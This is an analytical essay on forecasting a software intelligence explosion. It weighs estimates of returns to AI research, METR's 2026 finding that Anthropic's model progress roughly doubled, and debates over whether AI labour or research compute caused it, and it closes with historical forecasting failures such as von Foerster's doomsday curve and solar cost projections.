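In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can run two copies. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Growth is exactly exponential when each doubling takes twice as many papers as the one before.

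Eth and Davidson's most relevant evidence on r in real research came from image recognition, where the computation needed for a given performance halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of authors publishing in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for fields that have less in common with work on leading AI models were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

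Eth and Davidson then adjusted the figures by judgment. Efficiency data omit much of the progress from new capabilities and from improvements made after the main training run, each of which might double r, giving a best guess of 1 to 4. However, all the historical gains came while compute was growing, and some probably depended on that growth. Assuming constant compute, they lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 and put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%. The adjustments are as large as the distance between the data and the threshold, so they affect the answer at least as much as the measurements do.

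In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how far such an explosion would go. They put r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and combined it with guesses about the initial speedup from full automation and the distance to the limits of software. They concluded that the explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but was somewhat unlikely to compress more than ten years into that time. One reader objected that the paper understated how crude its estimates were. The model has few parameters, but Davidson and Houlden chose their values through a 40-page analysis with several economic models and a simulation.

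Varying r alone within its range leads to very different outcomes. The table assumes that the first software doubling takes one month, that compute stays constant and that researchers never duplicate work.

| Returns, r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 3 doublings in the first year |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 5 doublings in the first year |
| 1 | 1 | 12 doublings in the first year |
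| 1.2 | 0.89 | infinite after 9.2 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | infinite after 2.5 months |

The equation that produces the infinite values must stop holding before software reaches them. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall towards zero as software approaches its limits, so an explosion would end when r dropped below 1. They suspect the limits are far away. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP between birth and adulthood, while in early 2025 developers were training the largest models with close to 10^26, nearly 100 times as much.

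Progress can still be fast for a time when r is below 1. At 0.7, software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson very roughly estimate that AI was already improving 64-fold a year from software and hardware together, so even this "fizzle" would roughly match that pace through software alone, with AI that could already do all of AI research. A forecaster who wants to know how soon AI will reach a particular level therefore needs the initial speedup as well as r.

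Later estimates have not settled whether AI research is above the threshold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts r at 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and at 1.26 for computer vision. The language-model range is entirely above 1, but it also comes from a period when compute was growing rapidly.

### Two conditions for an explosion

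Estimates of r for a fully automated laboratory don't indicate whether AI will fully automate one. In October 2026, Tadepalli replaced full automation with two separate kinds of improvement, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Doing the same task better counts as greater efficiency, because the model treats higher quality on a task as equivalent to using less compute.

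Both improve with the level of AI technology, A. The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ), and efficiency grows in proportion to A^η. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1. The returns to research for efficiency and capability are then

r_E = λη/β

r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

An explosion requires the values for both efficiency and capability to be above 1. Progress in efficiency alone eventually stalls because the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest, and progress in capability alone stalls because a fixed stock of compute has to cover more and more tasks. If a company has 100 human researchers and enough compute for the equivalent of 1,000 more, its total research effort can't exceed that of 1,100 researchers, however many tasks AI learns to do. More efficient software raises that limit by letting the same compute run more AI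 researchers.

Tadepalli's central estimate is that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli inferred the growth of capability from METR's time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, and uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate how much research work lies in longer tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Tadepalli counts only the 46% of horizon growth that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker attribute to software, since compute wouldn't grow in this kind of explosion. With an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, capability returns come to 3.45.

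Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| | Central estimate | Median in simulations | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, which therefore produced an explosion. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges represent the spread of published evidence, much of it weak. The central estimate is also so close to the threshold that lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

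Efficiency growth is the most important unknown. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Estimates of this number differ more than tenfold on a logarithmic scale. The prices of openly available models imply that the computation needed for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. Another source attributes most of the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 to scale-dependent algorithms. Without these, efficiency grew about 9% a year, which would put efficiency returns at roughly 0.1. That is probably too low here, because automated researchers would have today's large stock of compute, and scale-dependent algorithms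 help at that scale. Still, much of the apparent return to research could depend on growing compute.

By contrast, knowing the exact growth rate of METR's time horizon would barely reduce the uncertainty. If the horizon doubled every 196 days instead of every 131, capability returns would fall from 3.45 to about 2.3, still well above the threshold. A steeper time-horizon curve barely raises the chance of an explosion in this model because the efficiency condition is usually harder to meet.

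The capability condition is fairly robust to changes in single inputs. Capability returns would be about 1.4 if either each doubling of the horizon automated only 30% of the remaining work or research required its tasks in fixed proportions. With both changes, they would fall to 0.5. The assumption that task length determines whether AI can do a task is more questionable. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did all the engineering in a six-day project but failed on judgment. If tasks that require judgment don't become easier for AI as its horizon grows, the horizon will overstate the growth of capability.

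Tadepalli's model leaves out training and experiment compute, and a shortage of either could stop an explosion even if both returns are above 1. The model also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgment. The first omission could make an explosion look too likely and the second could make it look too unlikely, and the model gives no way to tell which effect is larger.

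### Growth to infinity and generation time

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that under other reasonable assumptions, growth can be faster than exponential without doing so.

Suppose that the growth rate is any positive function of capability, dA/dt = f(A). Gaining a small amount of capability dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

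t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, capability reaches infinity at a finite time t*. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral is 1. If f(A) = A, the integral is a logarithm, which grows without limit, so capability grows exponentially but never reaches infinity in finite time.

Functions such as A × log(A) fall between these cases. Growth is then faster than any exponential, but the integral is still infinite, so A remains finite at every date. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 520 at time 1, 24 million at time 2 and 10^20 at time 3. Ord suggests that research could follow this pattern if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Few functions fall in this range, and growth could easily leave it if ideas became harder to find or researchers duplicated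 work.

Growth without an asymptote is much more likely because each round of improvement takes time. In a calculus equation, capability can feed back into research continuously, but an AI company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can contribute. A finite number of finite gains can't produce infinite capability, so an asymptote requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. That is possible only if the time per round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. For example, the total time is one year if the nth round takes 1/2^n years, but it grows without limit if the nth round takes 1/n years.

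For example, suppose each generation of AI doubles capability, the first takes six months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The generations finish after 6, 9, 10.5 and 11.25 months, and capability becomes infinite at month 12. The table gives the number of completed doublings when no generation can take less than a certain time.

| Month | No floor | One-month floor | Three-month floor |
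|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | infinite | 4 | 3 |
| 18 | – | 10 | 5 |
| 24 | – | 16 | 7 |

By month 24, capability has risen about 65,000-fold with a one-month floor and 128-fold with a three-month floor. All three cases, including the one without a floor, produce the same data for the first ten months. The path without a floor separates from the one-month path only at month 11.25, about three weeks before it becomes infinite. Fitting a curve to the data can't reveal the floor before growth reaches it, although a company might know how long its training runs and experiments have to take. Ord recommends that governments consider requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

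Growth in this example is exponential once it reaches the floor, but if each generation brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth could keep accelerating without an asymptote. Suppose an AI's capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by only ten percentage points a month, capability never becomes infinite, even though these first months look like the start of hyperbolic growth.

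The minimum time for each round of improvement depends on which feedback loop contributes most to progress. Ord estimates that improving the software tools around a model can take seconds, improving its main training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. The quickest loops are unlikely to sustain an explosion, because better tools can improve the performance of an unchanged model only so far.

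Eth and Davidson reply that training itself could become much quicker. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could make its training runs a third as long and still use ten times as much effective compute in each. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many runs would take 20 months in total. At 75%, they would take eight. Companies would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten runs, which leaves less for improving AI, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that r might not stay above 1 as a result. Davidson earlier estimated that training time would make the transition from full automation to superhuman AI one to three times as long.

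A forecast of fast takeoff doesn't require an asymptote. Even with the three-month floor, growth is 128-fold in two years, compared with 16-fold if generations still took six months. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. This could be dangerous even if research didn't speed up any further.

### The case against a self-sustaining loop

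People disagree about recursive self-improvement, the usual name for AI improving AI, partly because they define the term differently. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note that shares two authors with an earlier paper of almost the same title, describes two uses. Some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth or full autonomy. Forecasts of explosive takeoff depend on the stronger claim.

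In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress. But using the model from that earlier paper, Naam estimates that this loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam also argues that ideas keep getting harder to find, and that companies need exponentially more resources to maintain their pace and may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

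Jones's equation supports this last argument. According to Tadepalli's figures, research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year while efficiency grew at its recent rate. If a company stopped hiring, AI would have to increase the company's effective research labour by the same factor every year to keep progress from slowing. AI could therefore make a large and growing contribution to research without progress accelerating.

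The same equation shows when acceleration should begin. Suppose that human and AI researchers are interchangeable, human staff and compute stay constant, and AI supplies a share s of all research labour. A 1% rise in efficiency now increases total labour by only s%, so the growth exponent becomes

p = 1 + λs − β

This exceeds 1 only when s is greater than β/λ, or 1/r. If r is 1.2, AI has to supply 83% of research labour before progress accelerates, and if r is 2, it has to supply half. The lack of an obvious acceleration today is therefore weak evidence about what would happen after full automation, especially if r is only slightly above 1.

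That reply may not be enough to answer Naam. Kwa's central estimate of the labour uplift at Anthropic was 2.5, which would mean that AI already supplied 60% of effective research labour there. If the strength of the loop is AI's share of that labour times the returns (s × r), and it has to reach 1, then Naam's claim that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak implies returns of only 0.17 to 0.33. The published central estimates that Tadepalli collected are all between 0.8 and 4. For Naam to be right, AI must contribute much less than Kwa estimated, returns must be much lower than most researchers think, or AI must be a poor substitute for human researchers.

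Poor substitution is plausible. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that agents are good at improving a single measure, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI observed are consistent with this. If AI mainly speeds up coding and well-defined optimisation, making it faster at those tasks adds little, and the loop is weaker than the 60% figure implies. Tadepalli's model allows for this, but in it the problem can shrink as AI takes over more kinds of task. The disagreement is then about whether AI will learn the remaining tasks quickly enough.

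A precise figure for the strength of the loop is also hard to trust because METR describes the calibration of the model Naam used as very loose and a first draft. The most uncertain part is how much algorithmic progress would speed up as AI becomes more capable, and the strength of the loop depends directly on this. METR doesn't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. But the calibration could be wrong in either direction, so its looseness weakens Naam's estimate without supporting a high one. Naam also calls for better data and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

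Constant compute is a more serious problem for the optimistic estimates of r, because it would limit experiments. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. They add that automated researchers could design experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the result was clear, work on methods that need little compute, and learn from small tests. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

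Eth and Davidson concede that these replies are weaker if useful experiments have to grow with the best models. They also note that each increase in compute may have made new easy discoveries available to past researchers, and that these would run out if compute stopped growing. Returns in a software explosion could then be well below 1 even if historical returns were above it.

Even an explosion in software might not produce AI that surpasses people at everything. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research isn't sufficient for general superintelligence. Ord similarly argues that much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check, and that even unlimited effective compute might not help AI much on other tasks. This wouldn't rule out a fast takeoff in programming or mathematics, but it would mean that a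 forecaster couldn't treat growth in software efficiency as growth in every ability.

Much of this dispute is about what happens when research labour grows but compute doesn't, which has hardly ever happened in modern AI. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence, and Whitfill and Wu already plan to run some.

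## Measured acceleration at Anthropic and what caused it

Researchers are planning experiments on the returns to research, but for now the most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from one company, Anthropic. Its models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before. This speedup can support very different forecasts, depending on its cause. If AI did most of it, better models should speed up research further, and progress may keep accelerating. Hiring or a new training method could also have raised the pace, but that boost would fade without more hiring or more new methods. If the main cause was a larger supply of chips for experiments, the new pace depends on that supply.

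### What METR measured

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

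The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits a line with one bend to the scores over time and divides the slope after the bend by the slope before it.

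METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. These assumptions set the scale of the index, and stretching its upper end moves recent models further apart, which makes the acceleration look larger.

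The ratio also depends on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the later speedup. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with little change in pace otherwise. Adding the latest internal models makes this less plausible, which strengthens the case for a lasting change. It also raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

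METR also relied on evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The public evidence is enough to show that progress at Anthropic sped up, but accepting the twofold estimate depends heavily on trusting METR's judgment.

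The cause is even harder to check. METR is confident that training compute didn't grow fast enough to explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify behind Mythos Preview to human research, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

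In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion as well. AI still mainly helps people do research. It can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described early signs that it soon might.

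### From doubled progress to tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the size of that speedup. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

The calculation starts by treating capability as effective compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Ryan Greenblatt's estimates, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, attribute about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. If a is the speed of algorithmic progress relative to its old rate, doubling the total requires

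2/3 × a + 1/3 = 2

so a is 2.5. If algorithms and training compute had contributed equally, a would be 3. Cotra also gets 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Cotra then assumes that research labour and experiment compute are equally important, so that algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute doesn't grow faster than before, labour has to produce the whole two- to threefold increase, so it must rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.

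The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's human staff isn't growing faster than before, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to sustain the doubled pace. Cotra guesses that, after several months of faster progress, the necessary uplift has reached about 10, but says it could be substantially higher or lower.

Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much labour matters relative to experiment compute. The formula that Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, but Greenblatt also considers a split of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, with either labour or compute having the larger exponent. The table shows the uplift needed to double overall progress, assuming that algorithms supplied two-thirds of the old progress. It leaves out the effect of ideas becoming harder to find.

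| Exponent on labour | Exponent on experiment compute | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 21 |

Greenblatt estimates that doubling progress would require an uplift of about 8-fold under the AI Futures Project's model. In April 2026 Anthropic put the requirement at roughly 40-fold, ten times the fourfold uplift its staff had reported. Redwood Research objects that a true 40-fold uplift would much more than double progress. Greenblatt's formula gives a speedup of more than fivefold for an uplift of that size, though he trusts it only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

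All these figures measure how much faster people work. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some work.

### How much faster researchers say they are

In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the calculated tenfold uplift. But the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence.

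People often misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa (2026) attributes part of this error to inexperience with AI, which is unlikely to be a problem at Anthropic. More formal surveys at the company also had weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) criticised one for its small sample, question framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. Averages can be misleading too. The forum user wunan quotes an earlier result in which heavy users reported a median uplift of two but a mean above three, so some much higher answers must have raised the mean.

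The answer also depends on how people interpret the question. Redwood Research distinguishes labour uplift from how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The second figure can be much higher, because it also counts low-value code that researchers write only because AI makes it easy.

Staff surveys were already reporting much more uplift than outside estimates in spring 2026. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift for Mythos Preview, while Greenblatt's low-confidence guess was about 1.55. The AI Futures Project considered the same survey along with other evidence and estimated that coding was twice as fast. If the October polls overstate uplift in the same proportion as Greenblatt thought the spring survey did, the true figure is about 4.7 instead of 12. Greenblatt's formula then gives overall progress 1.9 times as fast as before, which matches METR's measurement,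 while an uplift of 12 gives progress almost 3 times as fast. The closeness of the match is partly luck, since the discount is itself a guess. Still, the polls fit an uplift of 5 about as well as one of 10, so they do little to confirm Cotra's figure.

### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra expects researchers to speed up further as AI improves, and argues that this acceleration could compound extremely rapidly. If it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That condition is demanding, because Cotra's calculation implies that progress would eventually slow if the uplift stayed at 10.

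METR's ratio can't show whether acceleration is compounding, because it compares average progress in one period with average progress in another. The table gives four ways in which Anthropic could have made 1.9 years of progress at its old pace between October 2025 and October 2026. In the last three, progress starts at the old pace and speeds up smoothly.

| How the pace changed | Pace in October 2026, relative to the old pace | Progress in the following year, in years at the old pace |
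|---|---|---|
| Jumped at once, then stayed constant | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Rose by the same amount each month | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Rose by the same percentage each month | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Rose by the same percentage with each equal gain in capability | 4.3 | infinite in less than four months |

On the last path, the pace doubles each time AI makes as much progress as used to take about 11 months. The infinite result is impossible in practice because each round of improvement takes time, but even if this path continued only briefly, it would fit Cotra's extrapolation. The first path uses the same measured average but implies no further acceleration.

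METR's account of late 2025 makes the smooth paths less likely. If hiring or other human efforts caused much of the initial speedup, the pace probably jumped early in the period, leaving less room for it to rise afterwards. But METR also thinks that AI's share of the speedup has grown, so the pace could have started to compound later in the year. Measuring the slope over the most recent months would help show which happened, although a few models and several months may be too little data to distinguish a rising pace from noise.

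Superintelligence would also require good research judgment, which the index covers poorly. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning leading models already score close to the maximum.

### Research compute as a second cause

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that it probably didn't. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more compute to run the tests. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in research compute.

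Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's exponents. Suppose AI makes research labour K times as productive. In Greenblatt's formula, the value of another chip depends only on the ratio of labour to compute, so if chips cost the same as before, a company that was already spending sensibly should multiply its research compute by K too. Algorithmic progress then speeds up by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, describes how Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. This reduces AI's share to 44%, attributes 36% to research compute, and leaves the remaining 20% unexplained.

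The same reasoning greatly reduces the uplift AI must have provided. With Greenblatt's figures, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. This would take an uplift of 5.3 if only labour changed, but an uplift of 2.5 would be enough if research compute rose in proportion, which matches Kwa's central estimate from July. The next table separates the two effects for that case.

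| Change from the old trend | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Labour uplift of 2.5, no extra research compute | 1.44 |
| 2.5 times the research compute, no labour uplift | 1.34 |
| Both | 2.0 |

Some of what staff told METR fits this account. Researchers used to skip experiments that took a day or two to write, and now try many more ideas. One said they were now short of "ideas & compute" but no longer of code. METR's view that experiment compute won't be a significant bottleneck over the next year also fits, if Anthropic can provide more of it.

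It is less clear whether Anthropic increased research compute this much. If its total compute spending grew at the steady fourfold rate in You's estimate and chip prices fell as usual, Anthropic could have raised research compute 2.5-fold above trend only by giving research a larger share of the total, for example 50% instead of 20%. The extra compute would have had to come from training runs or from serving customers.

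Tadepalli accepts that extra compute may become more expensive as Anthropic uses more of it. The company would then add less compute, and AI would deserve more of the credit. But AI's share of the combined gain from labour and compute would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when that cost rises fourfold. Anthropic may also have been slow to move chips into research, which would raise AI's share. But the share would reach 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the optimal adjustment, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe a full year into the speedup.

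That objection is weaker than it sounds. By the same formula, AI would account for 80% of the combined gain if Anthropic had raised research compute to 1.5 times its trend level, say from 20% of total compute to 30%. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the share rose to 30% or to 50%. Monthly figures for Anthropic's research compute would do much to settle the question.

A larger exponent on labour would also increase AI's share. Tadepalli replies that a company minimising its costs should spend on each input in proportion to its exponent. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which would put labour's exponent below 0.55 and AI's share even lower.

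Part of the disagreement may be about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought extra research compute only because AI had made more experiments worthwhile, then AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted it this way. Barlark finds this plausible but thinks such a large accounting choice should be explicit. Both attributions can then be correct, but a forecaster needs to know how much progress would slow without the extra compute, and METR's 80% figure doesn't measure that.

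The distinction also affects Anthropic's safety policy. Under the July 2026 version, acceleration is dramatic if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. AI must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup below two, and Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. If Tadepalli is right, that may depend on whether Anthropic counts compute it added because of AI.

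### What happens if compute growth slows

The two attributions give different forecasts for a chip shortage. Suppose first that Anthropic has to return its research compute to the old trend, and then that growth in its training compute also halves. If we use Greenblatt's figures and attribute the whole acceleration to the listed causes, the pace changes as follows.

| Cause of the doubled pace | Before the shortage | Research compute back on trend | Training compute growth also halved |
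|---|---|---|---|
| Labour uplift of 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.83 |
| Labour uplift of 2.5 and 2.5 times the research compute | 2.0 | 1.44 | 1.27 |

If AI labour alone caused the speedup, most of it remains during the chip shortage. If research compute contributed as much as Tadepalli thinks, nearly three-quarters of it disappears. If the cause was a one-time gain that has since run out, the shortage slows progress to 0.83 times its old pace. The first estimate is probably too optimistic, because Anthropic also needs chips to run the AI that does the work.

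A compute shortage would also weaken the feedback. Each doubling of labour uplift doubles the speed of algorithmic progress if research compute rises with uplift, but increases it only 1.46-fold if research compute can't increase. This is a reason to doubt Cotra's extrapolation when compute is scarce, even if AI caused most of the acceleration so far. Tadepalli concludes that policies limiting research compute would slow AI progress more than METR's attribution suggests.

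The effect of slower compute growth would also build up over time. Kwa calculates that tripling compute each year increases effective research input about 1.6-fold a year, even without more labour. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the increase would be 1.2-fold. To make up the difference, labour uplift would have to grow 1.8-fold a year on top of the growth already needed to keep up with harder problems.

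## How trend forecasts and mechanistic forecasts have fared

It will take a year or more to find out whether Anthropic's faster progress compounds, as Cotra expects, or depends heavily on chips, as Tadepalli argues. Many older forecasts can already be checked, and both trend and mechanistic methods have produced large failures. One of the best known forecasts reached its deadline in November 2026.

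### The population curve that became infinite

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* that dated doomsday to Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The bracket shrinks to zero in November 2026, when N becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, with an exponent p of about 2. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

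Von Foerster and colleagues gave a reason for the shape of their population curve. Animals compete for food, so crowding tends to slow their population growth, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might develop better technology and grow faster. The curve seemed to fit the data, typically missing population estimates by about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same equation to predict the date when the curve reaches infinity to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

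The table compares the curve with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Yearly growth on the curve | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
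| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 0.9% |

Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, the population was still slightly above the forecast curve. Judged by population size alone, the forecast would have looked almost perfect that year. But the population was by then growing only half as fast as the curve required, and its growth rate had been falling since about 1970. The curve was off by 12% by 2000 and more than three times too high by 2020.

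Cohen argues that the forecast failed because the equation didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Women had about five children on average in the 1960s and about 2.3 in 2020. The equation combined births and deaths into a single growth rate that could only rise with population. A model with separate birth and death rates could have included the fall in fertility, but its makers would still have had to predict when it would happen.

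Von Foerster and colleagues knew that fertility mattered, and their paper discusses keeping families to just over two children, perhaps through laws or heavy taxes. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the singularity to happen and thought that social, biological or ecological limits would hold population in check. On that reading, the curve was a conditional forecast of what would happen if nothing changed. The equation did not include an estimate of how likely that was.

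### Solar power and limits that didn't exist

Energy modellers made the opposite mistake with solar power, because their models contained limits that turned out not to apply. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared past cost projections with actual costs. Many of the projections came from integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy system and climate together and inform international climate policy.

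In 2014, nine modelling teams reported 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year. Over ten years, that lowers the cost by 80%, compared with 23% at 2.6% a year and 46% at 6%.
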